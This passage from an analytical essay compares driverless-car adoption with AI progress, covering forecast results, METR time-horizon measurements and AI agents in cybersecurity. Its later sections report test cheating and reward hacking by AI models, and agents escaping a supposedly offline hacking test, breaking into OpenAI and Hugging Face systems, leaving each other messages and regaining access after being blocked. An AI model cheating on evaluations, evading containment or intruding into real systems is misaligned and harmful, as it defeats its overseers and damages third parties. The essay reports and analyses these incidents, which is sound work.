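Waymo's 530,000 to 650,000 rides a week in September 2026 come to about 0.6% of the market by the institute's estimate of total trips. This is a little lower than the share given earlier, which used a smaller estimate of total trips based on Lyft's figures. Doubling every year from April 2025 would have brought the share to 0.7% by then, so Mayland's simple rule has been fairly accurate so far. Tesla's rides would raise the actual share slightly if they count as Level 4.

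| Forecaster | Share in 2027 | Share in 2030 | Growth needed from September 2026 to reach the 2027 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 7.3% | 20% | About 12 times |
| Median superforecaster | 2% | 8% | About 3 times |
| Median member of the public | 5% | 12% | About 8 times |
| Mayland | 2.2% | 17.3% | About 3.5 times |

The median expert's figure for 2027 now looks out of reach. Even if Waymo meets its target of 20,000 cars by the end of that year, five times as many as in October 2026, and keeps them as busy as they were then, its share would be only about 3%. The superforecasters' figure of 2% looks much closer, though it may also prove a little high. The experts were unsure of their forecasts, and the median expert gave a one-in-four chance that the share would be below 2.3%.

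One panellist's written reasoning helps to explain the high forecasts. They projected that Waymo's fleet would grow from 1,500 cars to 3,500 in 2026 and 8,200 at the end of 2027, which implied 1.4% of trips. The panellist then raised the forecast, partly because Tesla, with its factories, might deploy five times as many cars. In October, Waymo was slightly ahead of the projection, with about 4,000 cars, but Tesla was driving about a seventh of Waymo's weekly autonomous miles.

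Several panellists with low forecasts cited the history of driverless cars. One called the technology "absolutely notorious historically for overpromising and snail-like progress". Another expected growth to be closer to linear than exponential because Waymo had to tune its cars for each region, down to individual intersections. The low forecasts are proving more accurate than this expectation of near-linear growth, as Waymo's rides have at least doubled since April 2025.

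Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He thinks panellists who expected 7% were assuming that robotaxis would spread as fast as AI improved, even though each new city has its own regulations and physical obstacles. This is the same idea as last-mile friction, and it has been accurate on this question.

### A Millennium Prize problem by 2030

In the second survey, the institute asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous math problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each one. By the summer of 2025, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

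Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same median chance for the end of 2030, 20.4% and 20.5%. The median expert gave 10% for the end of 2027 and 60% for 2040. The experts disagreed widely, and a quarter of them gave less than 30% for 2040. One mathematician on the panel, answering a related question about a mathematics test, was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math".

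Mayland was more hopeful, at 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He noted that the problems were about a century old on average and that people had solved only one. But he also had Moravec's paradox in mind, and tried not to assume that the problems would be as hard for machines as for people. The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, at the start of 2025. Hassabis said his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems, and Mayland had to decide whether this was hype.

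It was nearly right about the date, though another company solved the problem first. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that 10,000 AI agents directed by its mathematicians had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down. Scientific American reported that this solved the problem as the Clay Mathematics Institute had written it, but that some mathematicians might see the method as a loophole.

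A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with the company's model Claude. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and confirmed it the next day.

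Alpöge chose the direction of the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The panel's question covered this kind of collaboration. The AI's help counted as substantial if most of a group of five specialists judged its part original, important and probably impossible without AI. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) pointed out that the Navier–Stokes paper was also joint work between mathematicians and AI models.

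The panel gave AI about a one in ten chance of success by the end of 2027, but AI helped solve two of the six remaining problems within about 16 months of the survey. Most members had badly underestimated what AI could do in mathematics.

### Why the forecast may still count as wrong

The panel's question may nevertheless stay open for years. Under rules that the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) published, it can award a prize only if:

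- a qualifying outlet has published the solution,
- at least two years have passed since publication, and
- mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution, as judged by the institute alone.

Mayland read these rules before forecasting and gave only a 2% chance for the end of 2027, because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. For the Poincaré conjecture, he counted seven years from the solution's publication to the institute's announcement that it had met the conditions.

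The Riemann proof has barely started this process. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge tried to produce a readable version but gave up on an "unreadable travesty" of more than 250,000 pages. A readable version would have to appear in a qualifying outlet by the end of 2028 to complete the two-year wait before the 2030 deadline. The Navier–Stokes result has a better chance of meeting the deadline because it already has a paper.

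But Mayland's reading may be too strict. Under Murphy and colleagues' wording, the Clay Mathematics Institute has to report credibly that someone has found a solution, but need not have awarded the prize. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, calls the announcement of a "found and formally verified" proof a moment of enormous historic significance. It also says that mathematicians face an arduous journey to understand the proof, and defends the "unhurried" evaluation. The organisers could reasonably accept this as the report they need or wait for a clearer one.

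The choice would change the Brier scores a great deal:

| Forecast | Score if the event counts in time | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, 10% by 2027 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Mayland, 2% by 2027 | 0.96 | Below 0.001 |
| Median expert or superforecaster, 20% by 2030 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, 40% by 2030 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Waymo's limited trial counted as a public service in 2018 because the scoring rule was lenient, whereas the strict rule here could mean that a theorem counts as unsolved even after it has been proved. The experts' low figures probably reflect mainly doubts about AI, though the prize rules may have led some panellists to lower theirs. Anyone who applied the two-year rule strictly would have put the chance for 2027 near zero, but the median expert put it at 10%, so most experts probably ignored the rule or read it loosely.

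### What the two questions have in common

The same experts were too optimistic about robotaxis and too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics. The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on robotaxis but not on mathematics. Brooks and Piekniewski were likewise more accurate about self-driving cars than about language models.

However, the comparison is not quite fair to the forecasters. The question about cars concerned a share of a national market, which requires many vehicles, permits and customers, while the one about mathematics required only a single success that a computer could check. The nearest equivalent for cars would be the first ride on a public road with no driver, which Google managed in 2015. Some of the difference therefore comes from comparing widespread adoption with a first success, rather than from comparing cars with software. The comparison also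 rests on only two questions, one of which concerns a year that hasn't begun.

An engineer who uses robotaxis to forecast AI should say which kind of event the forecast is about. AI replacing most office workers would be more like the robotaxi question, while an AI finding one new way to break into a computer system would be more like the mathematics question.

### Cars as a reason to expect slow AI

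Some panellists did use the engineers' argument when they forecast AI in general. The institute had asked whether AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. One panellist who expected slow progress wrote that driverless cars, after "15+ years of R&D and 100+ billions of dollars", showed how hard it was to complete a task from end to end. A roboticist on the panel doubted that machines with bodies would advance quickly, however good their "brain" was.

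The three options each paired progress in software with similar progress in robotics. In the slow scenario, AI assists researchers and no car has reached Level 5. In the moderate one, Level 5 taxis exist, and robots can load a dishwasher in any American home. In the rapid one, AI does years of research in days or weeks, and cars are 99.9% safer than human drivers. No option fitted someone who expected brilliant software but clumsy robots. One panellist predicted that combination, with rapid progress in most areas but not in robotics.

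The answers are also easy to misread as the probability of each scenario. On average, experts gave the rapid scenario 23% and superforecasters gave it 14%, but the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Someone certain that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" should have answered 25%, while seeing no chance that most would. The institute revised its report because of an error about this framing, according to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

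The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that separates office work from robots. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful mental tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

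The definition excludes physical work, so slow progress on robot hands can't directly explain these late dates. But the definition is very demanding in other ways, since a single occupation that is hard to automate would be enough to delay AGI. The survey also came before the autumn's mathematical results.

On narrower questions, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Since the previous summer, the superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's eventual effect on society by about twice as much as the experts had. So their low robotaxi forecasts don't come from generally expecting little from AI.

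### Why extinction estimates differ

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the median superforecaster's. In the 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than specialists did, which suggests that their lower estimate of the risk didn't come from expecting AI to develop slowly.

By a rough calculation, disagreement about when AGI will arrive could explain little of the gap between the two groups' extinction forecasts. Suppose that AI can cause extinction only after AGI arrives, and that both groups give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Dividing the 2022 figures by 0.8 gives a chance of extinction, if AGI arrives, of 3.75% for the specialists and about 0.5% for the superforecasters. On these assumptions, the whole eightfold gap comes from what they think would happen after AGI.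 However, the calculation combines different people's answers from different years, and in 2022 superforecasters may well have expected AGI to arrive later than they do now.

The superforecasters also seem more hopeful about AI. In 2026, about 70% of them expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts. This fits the idea that the groups disagree more about outcomes than about speed, but the evidence is indirect, since someone can expect AI to do good overall and still see a small chance of catastrophe.

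Last-mile friction could still matter after AGI arrives. A superforecaster might think that even a very capable AI would struggle to act in the physical world, for the same reasons that robotaxis spread slowly. Superforecasters' lower robotaxi forecasts are consistent with this view, but we can't tell from group medians whether the individuals who expect few robotaxis are the ones who see little danger. The panellists who brought up driverless cars used them to argue that AI would progress slowly, not that it would be harmless. A direct test would need robotaxi forecasts and extinction estimates from the same people, along with their reasons for both.

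## Software agents measured against driving

The forecasting panel's questions about robotaxis and mathematics were too different to show how fast each field was moving. METR, the group that found AI models failing more often on tasks that take people longer, has tried to measure software and driving on the same scale. It estimates that software ability has been doubling about five times as fast as driving ability. But the driving estimate is weak, and the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing.

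### What a time horizon is

An AI model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each model six tries at every task and fits a curve that relates task length to the model's chance of success. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is always shorter.

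The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and the model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster. Its chance of success varies between tasks of that length, rather than being even odds on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

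METR counts work as a long task only if it is one coherent piece, so solving a thousand one-hour maths problems does not count as a thousand-hour task.

### The comparison of July 2025

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon on its software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published that July, checked for a similar trend in other kinds of work. Most of the data came from published scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

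In science questions, maths contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. On one benchmark of computer use, more than 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks, so the agents often selected the right action but clicked in the wrong place. This fits Moravec's observation that perception and movement are harder to automate than reasoning.

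Tesla's driver-assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD), improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. METR found no field where progress was clearly slower than exponential.

### How METR built the driving figure

METR started with the average distance between disengagements, the moments when a human takes over from the system. The distances came from a website that combines surveys of Tesla owners with data from two tracking apps. METR then made four adjustments:

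1. It dropped software versions with few recorded miles.
2. It gave city and highway miles equal weight.
3. It turned distance into time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways.
4. It multiplied the result by ln 2, or about 0.69, because a car that fails at a constant rate has a 50% chance of lasting that fraction of its mean time between failures.

Suppose owners take over once every 400 miles, and the car drives half that distance at 30 miles per hour and half at 60. Its average speed is then 40 miles per hour, so it goes ten hours between disengagements and has a 50% horizon of about 6.9 hours.

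The assumed speeds hardly affect the comparison, though they look crude. They change every version's horizon by the same proportion, as does the ln 2, so the 20-month doubling time depends almost entirely on the owners' reports, which are the main weakness. METR acknowledges that people may use the system only where they know it works well. Drivers might also try harder roads as the software improves, which would hide some of the progress. And an owner may take over because the car is hesitating, even when there is no danger.

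The absence of Waymo is a bigger flaw. METR tracked the best model at each date for software, but only one company for driving. It says Waymo is probably far ahead of that company but doesn't publish the data needed to include it.

Waymo's figures might not settle the matter anyway. At its California rates of one stop for remote assistance every 14 hours and one collision every 11,000 hours, METR's method would give horizons of about 10 hours and 7,600 hours respectively. Stops per mile were not falling, so by that measure Waymo's horizon was not growing. Its earlier progress was also uneven. With staff at the wheel, Waymo reported to California a disengagement about every 5,600 miles in 2017 and every 30,000 miles in 2020. In 2021, when it drove much more in San Francisco, the distance dropped to about 8,000 miles.

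The two horizons also measure different things. A ten-hour drive counts as many short tasks in a row under METR's own rule about coherent tasks, so the driving horizon measures how rarely a car fails at something it can already do. The software horizon mostly measures how difficult a job a model can manage. The driving data also come from ordinary roads, while the rest come from benchmarks. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work because they are cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. The fivefold difference would therefore probably shrink if both sets of data came from daily use.

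### Five years of doubling

Small differences in doubling time grow enormous over five years:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Doublings in five years | Horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | Tesla's FSD | 3 | 8 |
| 7 months | METR's software tasks since 2019 | 8.6 | About 380 |
| 4 months | The same tasks since 2024 | 15 | About 33,000 |
| 2 months | The fastest rate in software and reasoning | 30 | About 1.1 billion |

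None of these is a forecast. The two middle rows describe the same tasks over different periods, yet they differ by a factor of 86. If a horizon of 100 minutes grew 33,000-fold, the model would have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes one person about 27 working years. Nobody has timed a person on such a task, and it is hard to say what success at one would mean. The doubling times also come from periods when companies were rapidly increasing their spending on computing and training, and could lengthen if that growth stopped.

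The factor of 8 for driving is no more reliable. It extrapolates from a few years of volunteers' reports about one system, and a redesign of that system or a change in who reports could easily alter it.

### The newest measurements

The 50% horizon has grown quickly since the comparison. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. In February 2026, METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. Those two figures are approximate because METR corrected a statistical mistake in its method a few weeks later. Over the six months, the 50% horizon grew about six times and the 80% horizon about two and a half times.

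By then the test was running short of tasks long enough to measure the models. Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks are that long, The Decoder reported. METR now labels estimates above 16 hours unreliable. METR (2026) had also measured human times for only five of its 31 long tasks when it enlarged the set in January.

GPT-5.6 Sol made the problem worse by cheating, which here means passing a task without doing it as intended. METR (2026) estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if cheating attempts are excluded, and over 270 hours if they count as success. The interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR said it did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

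In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results on a new set of longer, more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

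In late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the original analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but this has not been tested.

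Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models were moving through this easier range in 2024, when METR first noticed the four-month doubling, so some of that acceleration was probably an illusion. But the fast pace has continued well beyond 30 minutes, where each doubling reflects a real improvement.

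### Why software could improve faster

The most obvious advantage software agents have over self-driving cars is that their work is easier to test. An engineer can run a new program on a spare machine, watch it fail and go back to the previous version. This is partly why Christiano doubts that reliability will hold back programming as it held back cars. Carmakers use simulators too, but a simulator only imitates the street and the people on it, while the engineer can test the real program.

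Cheap retries also help, but only on tasks the agent can sometimes do. If an agent had an independent 50% chance at each task, five attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. But GPT-5 always failed at a third of the tasks near its horizon, and retrying those would be wasted effort. If it had even odds on the third with mixed results, five attempts would raise its overall success rate from 50% to only about 66%, and there would still have to be a way to recognise the successful attempt. Where a computer can check the answer, as it did with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an agent can fail thousands of times at no cost except the computing.

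Software is also cheap to copy. Waymo can expand only as fast as it buys cars and prepares cities, but a company with enough chips can start another thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon. Running agents can still be expensive. Some AI researchers now spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

An agent also doesn't have to run on a computer that fits in a car, and it usually has more time to work. A car at 60 miles per hour travels 88 feet every second, so its software has to act on whatever it has worked out so far, while an agent can spend another hour on a program it might have gotten wrong.

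Finally, coding agents, unlike driverless cars, help build their successors. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a heavily redacted METR study in early November suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If that estimate is right, the history of driverless cars is no guide to this speedup, because nothing like it existed for cars.

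### The case for transfer

All these advantages are weaker in work where mistakes do serious damage and are hard to spot. When Karpathy applied the lesson of cars to software in October 2025, he meant this kind of work, not all software. Someone who asks an AI for a small program for their own use can try again if it goes wrong. But in code that a company runs for millions of customers, he said, almost any mistake can create a security hole and may leak people's Social Security numbers.

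The argument is stronger than the comparison with cars suggests. Cars encounter rare situations by chance, but attackers deliberately search for the rare input that breaks a program. Restoring an earlier version of the software doesn't undo a leak. It also doesn't undo an agent's mistake in sending money to the wrong account or emailing a confidential file, because actions that affect other people can't be tried first in the kind of test environment that makes coding safe.

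Karpathy also argued that agents were worse than they looked. He had just written nanochat, a compact program for training a small chatbot, and had found coding agents of little use on it because it was unlike the code in their training data. He expected agents to take about a decade to work like a capable colleague.

He soon revised part of this. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from doing about 80% of his coding by hand in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December. A month later he said that coding agents basically had not worked before December and basically had worked since. He had expected a decade of gradual improvement, so this was a quick reversal. He still advised people to watch the agents closely on any code they cared about, because the errors had changed from simple slips to subtle misunderstandings.

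METR's data allow a rough test of his "march of nines", in which each tenfold cut in failures takes the same amount of work. On METR's original software tasks, each doubling of the horizon cut the odds of failure on a task of fixed length by a factor of about 1.8. A tenfold cut therefore takes about 3.8 doublings, or 15 months if each doubling takes four months. The wider gap between Claude Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons implies a factor of only about 1.4 per doubling, so each tenfold cut would take 25 months.

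METR's figures imply that a tenfold cut in Tesla's failures would take about five and a half years, which makes driving look slower to improve than software agents. Karpathy's estimate for Tesla implies only 20 to 30 months for each tenfold cut. If he is right about Tesla, software agents are gaining reliability at about the same pace as its cars did, or up to twice as fast. The horizons on the chart grow so much faster partly because they measure how difficult the work is rather than how rare mistakes are.

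This calculation extrapolates the curve well beyond the data. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as those at lower reliability, since the 50% and 80% trends have been similar. But they would start from a low level. On the original curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about five minutes.

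### Long and untidy work in 2026

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because each is self-contained and has clear instructions and an automatic test of success. METR also times people who are new to the problem, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new employee could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project might need much less time. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running a test.

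AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released two days before METR's update, describes how its researchers use coding agents. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, Udinmwen reports. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference, the stage at which a trained model answers users. Both are software work inside one company, so a single time horizon for software hides large differences between tasks.

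A 46% success rate on such tasks suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours, about one-thirteenth of the working-week horizon that METR found on its own tasks. If agents improved at real work as fast as they improve at METR's tasks, their horizon on real work would reach a working week in a little over a year.

The gap is larger at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared real work at OpenAI and Google with what people extrapolate from METR's chart. At 80% success, the horizons on real tasks were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolations for the same models were about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer. A gap like this would be expected if real work, like driving, has a long tail of odd situations that the benchmark leaves out.

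Naam answers several objections to the comparison. One is that employees sometimes ask for things that can't be done, and no improvement in AI would raise the success rate on those requests. Impossible requests probably explain only a little of the gap. If one request in ten were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's original curve, that would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of just over two.

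Naam also argues that agents' performance on real work is improving much more slowly than forecast, and Faisal reports that by Naam's figures the gap has roughly tripled since June. Some of that increase probably comes from the extrapolations. METR's trend would not quite triple in five months, so the gap could have tripled only if the extrapolated figures rose faster than that trend or performance on real work declined, and Naam says that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew. A few months of data from two companies can't establish a lasting slowdown, but they do show that METR's horizon shouldn't be read as the length of job an employer can give an agent without supervision.

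A smaller test at the research institute Epoch AI supports the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the institute's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the institute's standard for employees. One employer's tasks are a narrow sample, but Epoch's staff know AI well and could presumably get better work from the models than most employers could.

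METR's November update included tasks that no computer can score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Cheap attempts help least on tasks like these, because someone has to read every one. Yet the models have improved here too. A year ago METR rated their test designs "clearly below the bar", and it now rates those of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America. METR can't yet give a doubling time for such work, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends in it to remain hard to establish.

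## Software agents in use: intrusions and slow adoption

Employers judge an agent by how often it gets the job right, much as riders and regulators judge a driverless car. The engineers' third premise is that an AI system doing serious damage, or a person using one to do it, would meet the same friction that slowed cars. Two developments in 2026 help to test this premise. Agents broke into the computers of real organisations, and most American businesses were still not using AI four years after ChatGPT came out.

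### What a taxi needs and an intruder doesn't

The table compares the main causes of delay for driverless taxis with their equivalents for two kinds of software agent.

| Cause of delay | Driverless taxi | Agent doing office work | Agent breaking into computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare failures | Can kill, so must almost never happen | Costly in some jobs, cheap in others | Mostly cost computing time |
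| Proof of safety | Millions of miles of driving | Trials and audits | None |
| Permission | Regulators, often city by city | The employer, sometimes a regulator | None |
| Equipment | Cars, sensors, depots | Rented computing | Rented or stolen computing |
| Opponents | Few | Few | Defenders who watch, repair and block |

The intruder has the easier job in every row except the last. An AI company can refuse permission to use its best models, but this may not work for long. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets the agencies as believing that nobody can now keep these abilities from people who would misuse them.

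Repeated attempts help an intruder but count against a self-driving taxi. An intruder with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has a 95% chance of getting in at least once in 300 tries. A taxi that completes 99% of its trips has the same chance of failing at least once in 300 trips, and that failure rate would keep it off the road.

But real attempts are not independent. Suppose the 1% is an average across targets, where the agent succeeds on a fifth of its attempts against one target in 20 and never succeeds against the rest. An attacker who tries 300 different targets once each still has a 95% chance of getting in somewhere. One who picks a single target at random and tries it 300 times has only about a 5% chance, because the agent probably can't break into that target. Repeated attempts are therefore much more useful to a thief who will accept any target than to a saboteur who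 needs one particular power station.

Attempts also affect each other. Besides the warning that failures give defenders, a success may teach the attacker how to repeat it elsewhere.

### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026 several OpenAI models were taking a hacking test on computers that were supposed to have no internet access. They got around the restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and then into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers, and nobody had told them to attack either company.

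The test shows that repetition can help very little. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents that could not solve a task looked for another way to get the answer, and some got into other companies' systems. They gained nothing by doing so. Many already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted, but they wrongly believed the program also checked how they had found the answer.

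The agents were also supposed to work separately, but they managed to leave each other messages. Once one agent discovered a way onto the internet, others could use it, so their attempts were far from independent.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents. One team saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team closed one of the agents' routes to the internet and rebuilt the service, but the agents were back online the day the rebuild finished. OpenAI did not grasp the extent of the problem until an alert on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised connection.

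OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs hit the same company, which happened to share its name with the test's fictional target, so they count as roughly one event.

The test computers were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor, so these models did not have to escape to reach real systems. The models had been told that the computers were offline, and they mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. They used basic techniques against weak security. One model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and got into one.

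Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate is weak evidence of how hard it is to break into a company, because in nearly all the other runs the model was attacking a practice target. The two organisations Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed nothing, which is more informative. The earliest intrusions were in April, and Anthropic found them in late July.

This evidence is limited because both companies had told their models to attack something and had switched off safeguards that their public products have. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. It saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and its newest model stopped once it identified the target as real. The worst damage it found was access to passwords and a database with several hundred rows of real data. Even so, agents with no permission and no record of reliability got into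 at least four organisations without facing any of the obstacles that delayed Waymo.

### How good the models are at hacking

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, because it considered the model's hacking ability dangerous. Sceptics suspected the restriction was marketing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and separated two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software and working out how to use it.

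The model was clearly better at exploiting flaws. On an index combining about 15 tests, it was around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws was mixed. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving out up to $100 million of free use to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl is very heavily checked software, and its maintainers had already used other AI tools on it.

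Models have also improved at serious attacks, which take many steps. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found significant improvement on simulated attacks with many stages. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulations, an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. On a different test that requires a whole operation from start to finish, Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. That success rate might be high enough for an attacker, though no company would accept it from software it had bought.

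In May 2026, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* suggested that the new phase of cybersecurity might depend more on how well people direct the models and check their work than on fully autonomous hacking. That was reasonable at the time, but two months later OpenAI discovered that its agents had carried out a long intrusion that no human had directed.

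### The PHP scare

The best evidence of friction comes from October 2026. PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, had two flaws more than ten years old. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them. In 2026 another team used AI to build working attacks. When the PHP Foundation published fixes on 21 October, many experts, including Whittaker, expected mass hacking.

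The expected mass attacks didn't come. The next day, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. A day later, experts told Greig (2026), for *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, that most of the attack code in circulation worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. By late October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported confirmed break-ins but still no mass attacks.

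GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) gives a rare count of failed attacks. GreyNoise, a security company, runs decoy servers that attackers mistake for real ones. From 21 to 28 October it recorded 209,276 attempts from 414 internet addresses. Two succeeded, both from the same address and within an hour and a half. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, about 2,100 would have succeeded. Nearly all the attackers were instead repeating something that could not succeed.

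Skilled attackers did much better. On 25 October a group with suspected links to China used the flaws to take over 25 servers in four countries, including three servers in a network affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). The group had narrowed about 19,000 possible targets to 240 and took over roughly one in ten of those, compared with a success rate of one in 100,000 attempts on GreyNoise's decoys. One rate counts targets and the other counts attempts, but that difference can't explain so large a gap. The security firm that found the attack thinks the group used AI to help write its tools.

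Most websites seem to have been protected because the flaws were difficult to exploit and because the researchers and the PHP Foundation had spent months quietly getting fixes to the largest hosting companies. Neither obstacle resembles the many rare situations that self-driving cars face on the road. Such flaws may become easier to exploit as AI improves, since AI had already helped turn bugs that looked harmless into working attacks. There were months to prepare only because people who wanted to fix the flaws had reported them. Whittaker thinks "we got lucky", and Amazon saw signs of attacks four days before the fixes came out.

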